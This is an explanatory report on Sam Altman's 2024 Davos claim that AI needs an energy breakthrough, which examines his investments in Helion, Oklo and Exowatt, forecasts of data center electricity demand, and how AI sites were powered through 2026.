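# Sam Altman's Davos 2024 claim that advanced AI needs an energy breakthrough

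## What Altman said in January 2024 and what he had invested in

In January 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an interviewer during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, that artificial intelligence would need far more electricity than people expected. He said there was no way to supply it without an energy breakthrough, and gave nuclear fusion and much cheaper solar power with storage as examples. At the time he chaired a fusion company and a nuclear fission company, and had invested $375 million of his own money in the fusion company.

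### The interview

Altman made the remark on Tuesday 16 January, in an interview with Brad Stone of Bloomberg at Bloomberg House, a side venue the company ran during the Forum's week. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, also took questions. The recording is Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*. Some later accounts, such as Sloan (2024), *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot*, place the remark on a panel. Altman sat on a Forum panel two days later. Chan and Keaten (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’*, focused on his comments there about OpenAI's boardroom crisis, and the selection of his quotations in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) includes nothing about energy.

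In Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024), Altman agrees that "AI is going to need a lot more energy" and expects this to force investment in the technologies that can deliver it, "none of which are the ones that are burning carbon". Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024) quotes him as saying, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough." He added that this "motivates us to go invest more in fusion" and said he wished the world would embrace nuclear fission as well. In Sloan's longer quotation, Altman says before the "breakthrough" sentence that "we still don't appreciate" AI's energy needs, and after it he asks for fusion, or "radically cheaper" solar power plus storage, "or something at massive scale".

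Altman's statement contains three claims, and some could be true while others are false. The first is that AI will use much more electricity than people expected in January 2024, which has to be tested against forecasts from that time. The second is that existing energy sources, at roughly their existing prices, cannot meet that demand. The third is that the new supply will not come from burning fossil fuels. If demand exceeded every forecast and gas turbines met it, Altman would be right about demand and wrong about the other two. If chips became so efficient that demand barely grew, the second claim would remain untested.

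### What he left vague

"There" is the hardest word in the statement to interpret, because Altman didn't specify an amount of electricity, a date or the kind of AI he had in mind. According to a paraphrase in Ben's Bites' *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, he also said in the interview that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, would arrive soon but change the world less than people think. If "there" means AGI, and AGI is close, the breakthrough must be close too, which is a bold claim. If "there" means a world decades away in which everyone uses AI for nearly everything, the claim is much safer, but nobody can check it yet.

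The closest thing to a date comes from a few months earlier, in OpenAI's *Fusion Energy* (2023), a recorded conversation between Altman and David Kirtley, the head of the fusion company Helion. Near the end, one of them predicts that "we" could be meeting a large share of global electricity demand by 2035. The transcript does not identify the speakers, but the prediction is probably Altman's, because Kirtley seems to be the one who then praises the answer. The prediction is about fusion and sets no deadline for AI.

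"Breakthrough" is also unclear. Solar panels and batteries had been getting cheaper for years, and "radically cheaper" is a matter of degree. One possible measure is a cent per kilowatt-hour, which Kirtley gave as Helion's goal in the 2023 conversation and which is also the target of Exowatt, a solar company that Altman backed. Sloan puts the American industrial price in January 2024 at just above eight cents. By that measure, a breakthrough would cut the price to about an eighth of its January 2024 level, which would take some twenty years if the price fell by a tenth every year. But Altman gave no figure at Davos, so an ordinary run of price cuts could count as the breakthrough without contradicting him.

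His wish for more fission also makes the claim less clear, because fission is an old technology. If many ordinary reactors would be enough, the obstacles are money, permits and willingness to build, and "breakthrough" is a strained word for overcoming them. Altman put it differently in February 2026. Asked about AI's electricity use at a summit in India, he said the world needs to move very quickly toward "nuclear, or wind, or solar" (Fortune, 2026), all of which can mean equipment already on the market.

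There is also some tension between not knowing how much energy AI will need, as Bloomberg's headline puts Altman's view, and being sure that existing sources cannot provide it. He could be sure without an exact figure if even the low estimates were more than existing sources could provide, but that depends on what those estimates were.

### Electricity, fission and fusion

AI runs on specialised computer chips, which companies use for training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and it can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference is the use of the finished model. A single answer takes little electricity, but models answer requests continuously, and the total grows with the number of users. In both cases nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so a data center uses additional electricity for cooling.

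Sloan reported that in early 2024 the most popular AI chips drew about 1,000 watts each, roughly as much as a microwave oven. Raul Martynek, who runs the data center operator DataBank, told Sloan that a rack of computer chips used to need 10 to 20 kilowatts and that AI had raised this to between 40 and 100 kilowatts.

Those figures measure power, the rate at which energy is used. Energy is power multiplied by time, so one gigawatt (GW) running for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Meta, the owner of Facebook, expected to have more than 350,000 AI chips by the end of 2024. At 1,000 watts each, 350,000 chips would draw 350 megawatts, or 0.35 GW, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over a year of continuous use, they would consume about 3 TWh. Both units matter for Altman's claim because a region can generate enough energy over a year and still lack the power capacity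 for its busiest hour.

Fission releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei, such as uranium. Every existing nuclear power station uses it, and it supplied about 18% of American electricity in 2022. It leaves long-lived radioactive waste and carries some risk of a meltdown. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, as happens in the sun. A fission reactor holds a couple of years' worth of fuel in its core. Kirtley explained in the conversation with Altman that Helion's design instead takes in a small puff of fuel for each pulse, so cutting off the gas stops the reaction.

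Fusion was Altman's leading example of what AI needed, but in January 2024 it had never powered anything. Booth (2025), in *Why the AI Industry Is Betting on a Fusion Energy Breakthrough*, distinguishes two thresholds for energy output. At scientific break-even, the reaction yields more energy than it took to heat the fuel. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California did this in 2022 by firing giant lasers at a tiny pellet. At engineering break-even, the reaction yields enough energy to run the whole machine, and anything beyond that is net electricity, which a power station could sell. Nobody had reached engineering break-even when Altman spoke, and Fortune reported in May 2023 that most experts thought commercial fusion was decades away.

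### Helion, Oklo and Exowatt

Altman became involved with Helion in 2014. According to Booth, he came to the company's small office in Washington state with fusion textbooks and, over several days, persuaded its founders to aim for a working power plant sooner. He had just become president of Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, and it invested $1 million in Helion that July, according to Business Insider. A year later, Altman invested $9.5 million himself and became chairman.

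In November 2021, Helion (2021) announced that Altman had led a $500 million funding round, with up to $1.7 billion more to follow if the company reached certain milestones. It described him as its executive chairman. Goodwin, the law firm that advised him, reported in *Helion Completes $500 Million Series E Financing* (2021) that he contributed $375 million of the $500 million, his largest investment up to then. Axios (2021) reported that the round valued Helion at $3 billion. If the whole $375 million was invested on those terms, it bought him an eighth of the company, on top of what he already held. The money was for Polaris, a prototype that Helion expected to produce net electricity in 2024, the year of the Davos interview.

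Helion's first customer was Microsoft, which was also OpenAI's main backer. Helion (2023) announced in May of that year that it would supply Microsoft with electricity from its first fusion plant. Helion expected the plant to come online by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts within a year of starting, and it agreed to pay a penalty if it fell short. Earlier in 2023, Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and it also supplied OpenAI's computing. Fifty megawatts would run only about 50,000 of the chips described above, with no power left for cooling.

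The fission company is Oklo, which was designing small reactors. In Oklo's July 2023 announcement of its plan to go public, Altman recounts that he recruited the company to Y Combinator in 2014, invested in 2015 and had been its chairman since. Sloan describes the amount he invested as undisclosed. Oklo expected its first plant, producing up to 15 megawatts, to start in 2026 or 2027, but it had no licence to build one. AFP's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes nuclear startup public* (2023) noted that the American nuclear regulator had turned down Oklo's application in January 2022 for lack of information about accident risks.

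Oklo was going public through a merger with AltC, a special purpose acquisition company. Such a company is a listed shell that raises cash from the public, then looks for a private business to merge with, which gives that business a stock market listing. Altman had co-founded AltC with Michael Klein, a former Citigroup banker, as Confino (2023) reported. He was also AltC's chief executive, so he ran the buyer and chaired the company it was buying. The arrangement was public knowledge, and AltC's prospectus, reproduced by SPACInsider, had already listed him as chairman of both Helion and Oklo.

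The merger was still pending when Altman spoke at Davos. AltC (2023) reported to the American securities regulator that its stockholders had voted in October on an extension. They did not approve the merger until 7 May 2024. AltC's stockholders could ask for their money back instead of becoming part-owners of Oklo, and the merger required AltC to have at least $250 million left at closing. In January 2024, investors' enthusiasm for nuclear power could therefore help close a deal that Altman led. The deal ultimately provided $306 million, according to AltC (2024), and Altman stayed on as chairman.

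Exowatt, founded in 2023, became publicly known in April 2024, three months after the interview. Sloan reported that Altman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the investors who had put $20 million into it. The company makes units about the size of a shipping container that use sunlight to heat a block of material, store the heat and turn it into electricity when a customer needs it. At a cent per kilowatt-hour, this would be almost exactly Altman's second example at Davos, radically cheaper solar power plus storage. It is unclear whether he had already invested by 16 January. The $20 million was small compared with his stake in Helion.

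### Was he promoting his own holdings?

Altman said that AI could not advance without fusion or very cheap solar power with storage. He also wished for more fission, and by April 2024 at the latest he had money in a fusion company, a solar company and a fission company. His remark invited suspicion because anyone who believed it had a reason to think Helion and Oklo more valuable. Within days, Popular Science's *Sam Altman* mentioned his $375 million investment in Helion alongside the remark.

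Altman's defenders can point to the order of events to argue that he invested because he already believed AI needed an energy breakthrough, rather than adopting that view to help his investments. In 2014 he was saying that he wanted to steer Y Combinator's money towards hard technology, particularly nuclear energy, according to Contrary Research. He put his own money into Helion and Oklo the following year, when OpenAI was only just starting. He had also linked energy to AI before Davos. In July 2023 he told CNBC that a radically better future depends on lowering "the cost of energy" and "the cost of intelligence", as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and AFP wrote that he tied his nuclear investments closely to AI's demand for power. In the conversation with Kirtley, he said very cheap electricity would make possible "a lot of flops", meaning floating-point operations, a measure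 of computing work.

The dates support much of that. The early investments are good evidence that Altman had long believed in abundant clean energy, but weaker evidence that he had long believed AI would stall without it. His reasons for investing in Helion, as he gave them in the company's 2021 announcement, were averting climate disaster and improving people's lives, and did not include AI. His 2023 statements that do link energy to AI are also tied to his investments, since he spoke to CNBC on the day Oklo announced its merger, and the other conversation was with the head of Helion.

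Altman stood to lose $375 million if fusion failed, so he probably meant what he said about it, but he could still be wrong. His stake in Helion does not make his claim about AI's electricity needs false, but it is a reason not to accept the claim on his word and to look at what he left out. He asked for radically cheaper solar power without discussing how far solar could go at its existing price. He set fossil fuels aside in half a sentence, although many data center developers later turned to natural gas.

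Altman's financial interest also matters more for some of his claims than for others. Heavy demand for electricity benefits anyone who sells it, including owners of gas plants, and Altman, as head of OpenAI, was a buyer who would gain from cheap power whoever produced it. The claim that existing sources cannot meet the demand favours Helion and Oklo in particular because it rules out their competitors, so evidence from people without a stake in either company matters most for that claim.

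## Forecasts of how much electricity AI needs, 2024 to 2026

Altman gave no figure, so the only way to test his claim about demand is to compare forecasts from early 2024 with later forecasts and with the electricity data centers have used since.

### One training run

Electricity demand is easiest to estimate for a single training run, because the number of chips can be known. In August 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing trends, started its estimate from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network, the cooling and the power distribution bring that to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the run needed 27 megawatts of capacity.

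The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation as Llama's, but much less than 5,000 times the power. Chips had been gaining about 28% a year in computation per watt, which would make them about four times as efficient by 2030. Developers were also moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let a chip do about twice as many calculations with the same electricity. Finally, Epoch AI expected runs to last three times as long, which would spread the computation over more time and require less power at once. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need a little over 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or about 6 GW.

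Spreading the same work over more days reduces the power a developer needs but not the energy used. A run three times as long as Llama's 72 days, at a steady 6 GW, would use about 31 TWh. For comparison, a large aluminium smelter draws around 1 GW, and all American data centers averaged about 20 GW when Epoch AI made the estimate.

A year later Epoch AI made a new forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the American power industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts the largest run of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, so the earlier estimate falls in the lower part of the new range. The calculation uses yearly growth rates:

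growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Computation had been growing about fourfold a year, efficiency by 40% and run length by 26%, so power had been growing about 2.3-fold a year (4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26)). For the years to 2030, the forecasters put growth in computation at 4.2-fold a year, efficiency gains at 33 to 52% and growth in run length at only 10 to 20%. At those rates, the power of the largest run would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 megawatts in early 2025. After five years, the higher rate gives four times as much power as the lower one.

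The forecasters assumed that training runs would lengthen more slowly because many already exceeded 100 days, and a developer that trained for more than about 15 months would lose to a rival that started later with better chips and methods. This assumption is the main reason their forecast is higher than the historical trend. Growth in computation has the largest effect on the result, and its uncertainty range of 3.6- to 4.9-fold a year changes the 2030 figure nearly fivefold by itself. The range for efficiency changes it about twofold, and the range for run length by about half.

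The assumptions also affect one another. A developer that cannot lengthen its training runs may do less computation instead of buying more chips, and one with more efficient chips may do more computation instead of saving power. Cost could also slow growth. EPRI cites an estimate of $7 billion for the Memphis cluster where Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3, and at the same pace of growth a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The forecast also does not consider whether anyone could deliver the power.

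So far, the largest sites have grown about as fast as the forecast requires. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity for a single AI data center doubled every ten months, or grew about 2.3-fold a year, from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a record of about 1,037 megawatts by November 2026, at an Amazon campus in Indiana that the AI company Anthropic uses. These figures leave out cooling, and a site can handle many jobs at once, so they are only a rough guide to the size of a training run. The planned sites that Epoch AI tracks would raise the record more slowly, to 2,263 megawatts in May 2028. At that pace, it would reach roughly 8 gigawatts at the end of 2030, within the forecast range but well below the top.

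### All data centers

Training is only part of AI's electricity use, and data centers also do much work unrelated to AI. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, written for the International Energy Agency (IEA), Spencer and Singh (2026) estimated that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of all electricity. These totals equal an average of about 55 GW in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030. The IEA's April 2025 forecast for 2030 was 945 TWh, and one of its key inputs was the number of servers that manufacturers were likely to ship (PV Tech, *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*).

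Two American forecasts start from different evidence. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which works for the US Department of Energy, based theirs on equipment shipments. For the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, they used market researchers' figures for shipments of servers and AI chips to estimate how many machines would be in service, assuming that an AI server lasts five years. They multiplied that number by the average power each machine draws, then added cooling and other overheads. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of American electricity.

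Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) counted data center projects for EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026*. Their low scenario assumes that most of the data centers under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030. Their high scenario includes all projects under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30% of those in early planning.

| Forecaster | Main input | Organisation's earlier forecast | 2026 forecast |
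|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, world | Server shipments | 945 TWh in 2030 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab, US | Shipments of servers and AI chips | 6.7–12% of electricity in 2028 | 9.5–15.3% in 2030 |
| Wilson and colleagues at EPRI, US | Building projects | 4.6–9.1% of electricity in 2030 | 9–17% in 2030 |

EPRI's revision matters most for Altman's claim because its earlier forecast dates from May 2024, four months after Davos (S&P Global, 2024). The lowest scenario in EPRI's 2026 forecast is about as high as the highest in its May 2024 forecast. Much of the apparent rise in Berkeley Lab's range comes from looking two years further ahead. Smith and colleagues now expect 464 TWh for 2028, in the middle of the laboratory's old range.

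The forecasts also differ from one another. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's 2025 forecast, which used a broadly similar method, had American data centers using about 430 TWh in 2030, more than 200 TWh below their own figure. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. If they are right about the United States and the IEA is right about the world, America's share of data center electricity would have to rise from about 45% to about two-thirds.

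### AI's share, and why capacity is not consumption

Epoch AI estimated that AI had about 30 GW of power capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of AI chips sold since 2022 by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030 if growth continues on trend. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI had expected that figure to be somewhat above 50 GW.

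Running 30 GW at full power for a year would take 263 TWh. AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Both numbers can be right because the 30 GW is a year-end total, reached after months of rapid growth, and assumes that every chip sold runs at full power. Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

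The gap is wider for grid connections, because operators ask for spare capacity to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assumed that data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average. Their 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, which would therefore need 148 GW of connections. Comparing that 148 GW with the IEA's worldwide average of 108 GW would wrongly suggest that American data centers will use more electricity than all the world's data centers.

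Ostrovsky compares the 100 GW for American AI with the average of 120 GW that US industry used in 2025. If the 100 GW is capacity, like most of Epoch AI's other totals, AI's average use would be nearer 60 to 80 GW, which is roughly 40 to 60 GW below industry's rather than 20 GW.

### Reasons to think the forecasts are too high

Announced projects are a poor guide to future demand. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power, which is a quarter of the total. Requests for grid connections can be even more misleading, since a developer can apply to several utilities for one project and build only where the first connection becomes available. In *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), EPRI warns against reading announced capacity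 as a forecast of near-term peak demand. Its scenarios allow for cancellations, but the high one still includes every project in advanced planning running by 2030, which looks optimistic beside Uptime's expectation.

Past growth has also been a bad guide to future growth. Koomey and Masanet write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that electricity use by data centers roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. Operators then focused on efficiency, growth slowed, and use hardly rose between 2010 and 2018. Extending the 2000 to 2005 growth rate to 2018 would have given a forecast of about six times the 2005 level.

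Koomey and Masanet argue that many recent assessments of AI "lack rigor", and that many assume AI will spread through the whole economy. They think its growth could be more moderate if businesses earn too little from it or users do not trust its answers, and they want forecasters to publish a range of scenarios. The American forecasts of 2026 do give ranges, and Koomey was one of the IEA report's reviewers, but outsiders can hardly check the assumptions behind the ranges. When Smith and colleagues kept the number of chips the same but assumed that AI servers answering users' requests were busier and drew more power when idle, their 2030 estimate rose by a fifth, to 782 TWh.

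They also had to revise some of the laboratory's earlier numbers downwards. Their new estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the laboratory's published range, partly because market researchers now report fewer AI chip shipments for 2023 and 2024. Market researchers have also cut their forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, though they now expect those chips to be more powerful and more expensive. EPRI's forecast of May 2024 now looks far too low, so recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions.

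Meanwhile, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, according to the IEA. Our World in Data cites Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text query and Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers already consume.

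Hardware alone has improved more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI site doubles every seven months, while its electrical power doubles every ten months. These rates imply about 40% more computation per watt each year.

### What demand has done since

Despite these gains, data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity use grew 3%, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew 50%. These figures are estimates, since nobody meters all the world's data centers, but they already account for the electricity saved that year by better chips and software.

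This is partly because people are giving AI heavier work. A simple chatbot gives a single answer, while an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often reasoning at length before each one. Our World in Data reports an IEA estimate of about 50 watt-hours for an agent's task with reasoning, about 200 times Google's figure for a text query. The true ratio is probably higher, because the IEA's estimate covers only the chips. More people are also using AI. Major providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, according to the IEA.

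Koomey and Masanet accept that demand for AI is outpacing efficiency. They attribute the growth to a new technology expanding quickly, not to efficiency itself. On that view, efficiency could catch up, as it did after 2005, once the expansion slows, but probably not soon. EPRI's Thomas Wilson pointed out in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that even a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to make much difference before 2029.

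The IEA expects data centers' electricity use to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 14% a year, which is slower than in 2025. It expects use at AI-focused sites to triple over the same period, or grow about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate of 50%. If use at these sites kept growing by 50% a year, it would reach nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects for all data centers.

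Altman's claim about demand has held up well in the United States, where the main power industry forecast from the months after Davos now looks much too low. The evidence is weaker worldwide. The IEA's central forecast has hardly changed since April 2025, and growth in 2025 was in line with it. Even in the United States, expectations for 2030 have risen much more than estimates of what data centers have already used, so a fall in AI investment could still prove him wrong. AI is also not the main reason American electricity demand is rising. In Smith and colleagues' central case, data centers of all kinds account for a third of the growth between 2024 and 2030.

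## How data centers got their power, and whether power limits AI

In 2025 and 2026, companies met AI's growing demand for power mainly with grid electricity and natural gas, using kinds of equipment that were already on sale when Altman spoke at Davos. Much of that equipment arrived late, and analysts disagree about how much the delays limit AI.

### What delays a large site

A developer can have a data center running within a year, but the infrastructure to power it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. The slow parts are grid upgrades, permits and large transformers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026).

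To get a grid connection, a developer first files a request. The grid operator then simulates the network at peak demand with the new site attached, to find which lines would overload and what strengthening them would cost. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator designs the physical connection and quotes a price for that too. The local utility starts building only after the two sides sign an agreement. Power plants go through a similar process, and their median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, data centers wait up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

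Joining the queue costs little, which encourages speculative requests. When a developer withdraws one, the operator may have to redo its studies for the projects behind it. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. In October 2025, requests to connect data centers to the main Texas grid totaled 143.5 GW, although the grid's highest demand ever was 85.9 GW.

Permits take time too. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company usually got local and state permits in six to nine months, but that the federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A gas plant on the site also needs an air permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, by Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

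The site also needs transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a usable level. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that delivery used to take 24 to 30 months and now takes four or five years. It attributes delays or cancellations affecting nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for 2026 to power hardware. Some of those projects might have failed anyway, since Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the large data centers they propose.

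Large gas turbines have the longest waits. The most efficient gas plants use a turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine, and waits for this equipment have reached seven years, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Manufacturers could expand, but earlier booms have made them cautious. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, shortly before orders collapsed. Its successor, GE Vernova, has promised to reach 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories. Expansion would also depend on the four firms that make nearly all Western turbine blades. These firms are much smaller than the turbine manufacturers they supply and would suffer most if the AI boom ended.

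### What is in short supply

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing and reports that the biggest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own. Its argument is based on how much electricity power plants can dependably supply at peak demand. American power plants' total capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth came from wind and solar. PJM, the grid operator for a region from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, counts only 13% of a solar farm's capacity as dependable at peak demand, compared with 78% for gas and 95% for nuclear. CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that dependable capacity had not grown since 2010.

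Works in Progress argues instead that the country has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it to data centers. In Texas, 42% of the grid's capacity sat unused half the time in 2024. But the same article reports that the grid operator PJM could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 and that the Texas operator expects a shortfall in summer 2028. The two accounts are compatible because there is energy to spare for most of the year, but dependable capacity is tight in a few peak hours. Adding more capacity means waiting for grid connections and equipment.

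More gas plants, solar farms and batteries would relieve these shortages. CSIS expects them to dominate new supply until about 2030, and expects new reactor designs to help significantly only by the mid-2030s. So although CSIS thinks electricity is holding AI back, its forecast does not support Altman's claim that a breakthrough is needed. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, warned in July 2025 that the American energy system was not equipped for AI's growth, but added that the country had the money and technical knowledge to meet it.

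Researchers at Epoch AI are less worried about power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 article by Anson Ho and colleagues on "why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that American supply would "probably" keep up with data centers, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power.

### What money can and cannot buy

At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a data center drawing 1 GW all year costs about $0.53 billion (8.76 million megawatt-hours × $60). Works in Progress puts the cost of OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. If the price of electricity doubled, the extra annual cost would be less than 2% of the construction cost.

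Delay costs a data center far more than electricity does. Pandey and colleagues estimate that AI computing can bring in $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site earns its annual electricity bill in under three weeks, and opening six months late costs it $5 to $6 billion in revenue, about as much as ten years of electricity. This assumes that customers keep paying current prices for computing, but even at half the revenue, paying double for power that arrived sooner would make sense.

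However, developers cannot always pay to get power sooner. Grid operators generally handle requests in the order they arrive, so a developer with a valuable project cannot outbid the others. Works in Progress proposes auctioning faster treatment. The three largest turbine makers are taking orders for 2028 and 2029, and higher offers do not immediately give them more trained machinists or blade factories. Developers also cannot pay regulators to approve permits. They can buy less efficient or more expensive equipment that is available sooner.

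### Gas turbines at the data center

Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center in Memphis, Tennessee, online in 122 days in 2024. The grid could reportedly supply only eight megawatts at first, so xAI rented gas turbines small enough to travel by truck, eventually installing 422 megawatts of them. The company also added large batteries to smooth out the sudden swings in power demand that AI training causes.

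Other companies followed, buying turbines derived from jet engines, as well as piston engines of a type used in ships. Pandey and colleagues put the cost of either at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt and the wait at 15 to 36 months. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it but still release carbon dioxide, cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt and take only weeks to install. By the end of 2025, 12 suppliers had each sold more than 400 megawatts of on-site gas equipment to American data centers.

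A data center without a grid connection can't draw on other power plants when a generator fails, so it needs spare generators. A plant that the energy company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio has 306 megawatts of turbines and engines to deliver 200 megawatts. The spares and the smaller, less efficient machines often make on-site power much more expensive than grid power. Most developers therefore use on-site power only until their grid connection is ready, and then keep the generators as backup. Nearly all the big AI clusters outside xAI still ran on grid power at the end of 2025.

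Gas also has room to grow. If Epoch AI's trend holds, the United States will have 100 GW of AI data centers by 2030, which implies adding at least 14 GW a year. According to CSIS, the country built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or 44 GW a year. Repeating that would be slow because the industry has shrunk since then and other customers also want turbines, but it would not require a new kind of power plant.

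### Demand flexibility, batteries and training across several sites

A data center that uses less power at peak times puts less strain on the grid. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in February 2025 that existing American grids could take roughly 100 GW of new data centers if those centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.5%, or 76 GW if they cut it by 0.25%. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* (2025), the 0.5% cut would mean reducing power by an average of 25% for about two hours at a time, for fewer than 200 hours a year. A 25% reduction for 175 hours comes to 0.5% of a year's energy.

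Varun Sivaram, who wrote the article, runs a company that sells software for this purpose. Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be flexible if it were easy. Their customers expect almost uninterrupted service, and nobody pays them to be flexible. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that markets can reward power producers for cutting output when there is too much electricity, but have no equivalent way to reward large users for cutting demand when there is too little. A flexible site would also still need its own transformers. Flexibility would not necessarily be clean either, because existing gas and coal plants would run more to meet the added demand outside peak hours.

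Batteries can keep the computers running through a short cut in grid power, but they usually last only two to four hours. They are better suited to smoothing sudden swings in demand, since thousands of chips working in unison can change a site's power use in under a second. Disturbances on this scale can affect the wider grid. 404 Media reported that when one data center disconnected from the PJM grid, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago.

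A developer can also divide a training run among several sites. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI described a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 0.8 GW, less than the largest AI data center had in November 2026. Sevilla and Troynikov expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, so they did not treat power at a single location as a hard limit.

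### Has solar power with storage become cheap enough?

Solar power with storage was the other breakthrough Altman named at Davos. Companies were already building a lot of both at existing prices. American developers added a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, and Texas went from almost no grid batteries in 2020 to 8.6 GW in October 2025. CSIS argues that the economics favour a mix in which solar supplies cheap energy, batteries cover fluctuations, and gas guarantees supply.

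Running a data center on solar alone is much harder. If panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, a 1 GW site needs at least 4 GW of them. The site also needs 14 gigawatt-hours of stored energy to run through a 14-hour winter night, and a 1 GW battery that lasts four hours holds only four. Cloudy weeks would require even more. Solar power with that much storage would be an obvious bargain at one cent per kilowatt-hour, the target of Altman's solar company Exowatt, but nothing about how developers bought power in 2025 and 2026 suggests that it was available at that price.

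Steady progress could still bring the radical price cut that Altman thought solar power with storage needed. According to Works in Progress, battery prices fell 98.8% between 1990 and 2024, or about 12% a year. At that pace, they would fall to an eighth of their 2024 level in about 16 years. Solar power with storage has already become a useful part of the supply without such a cut.

### OpenAI's Stargate

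Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank to build AI data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists the following plans for Stargate's seven American sites as of April 2026.

| Site | Planned capacity | Power source |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Grid and on-site gas |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
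| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new generation and storage funded by the developer |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Local utility, plus batteries |
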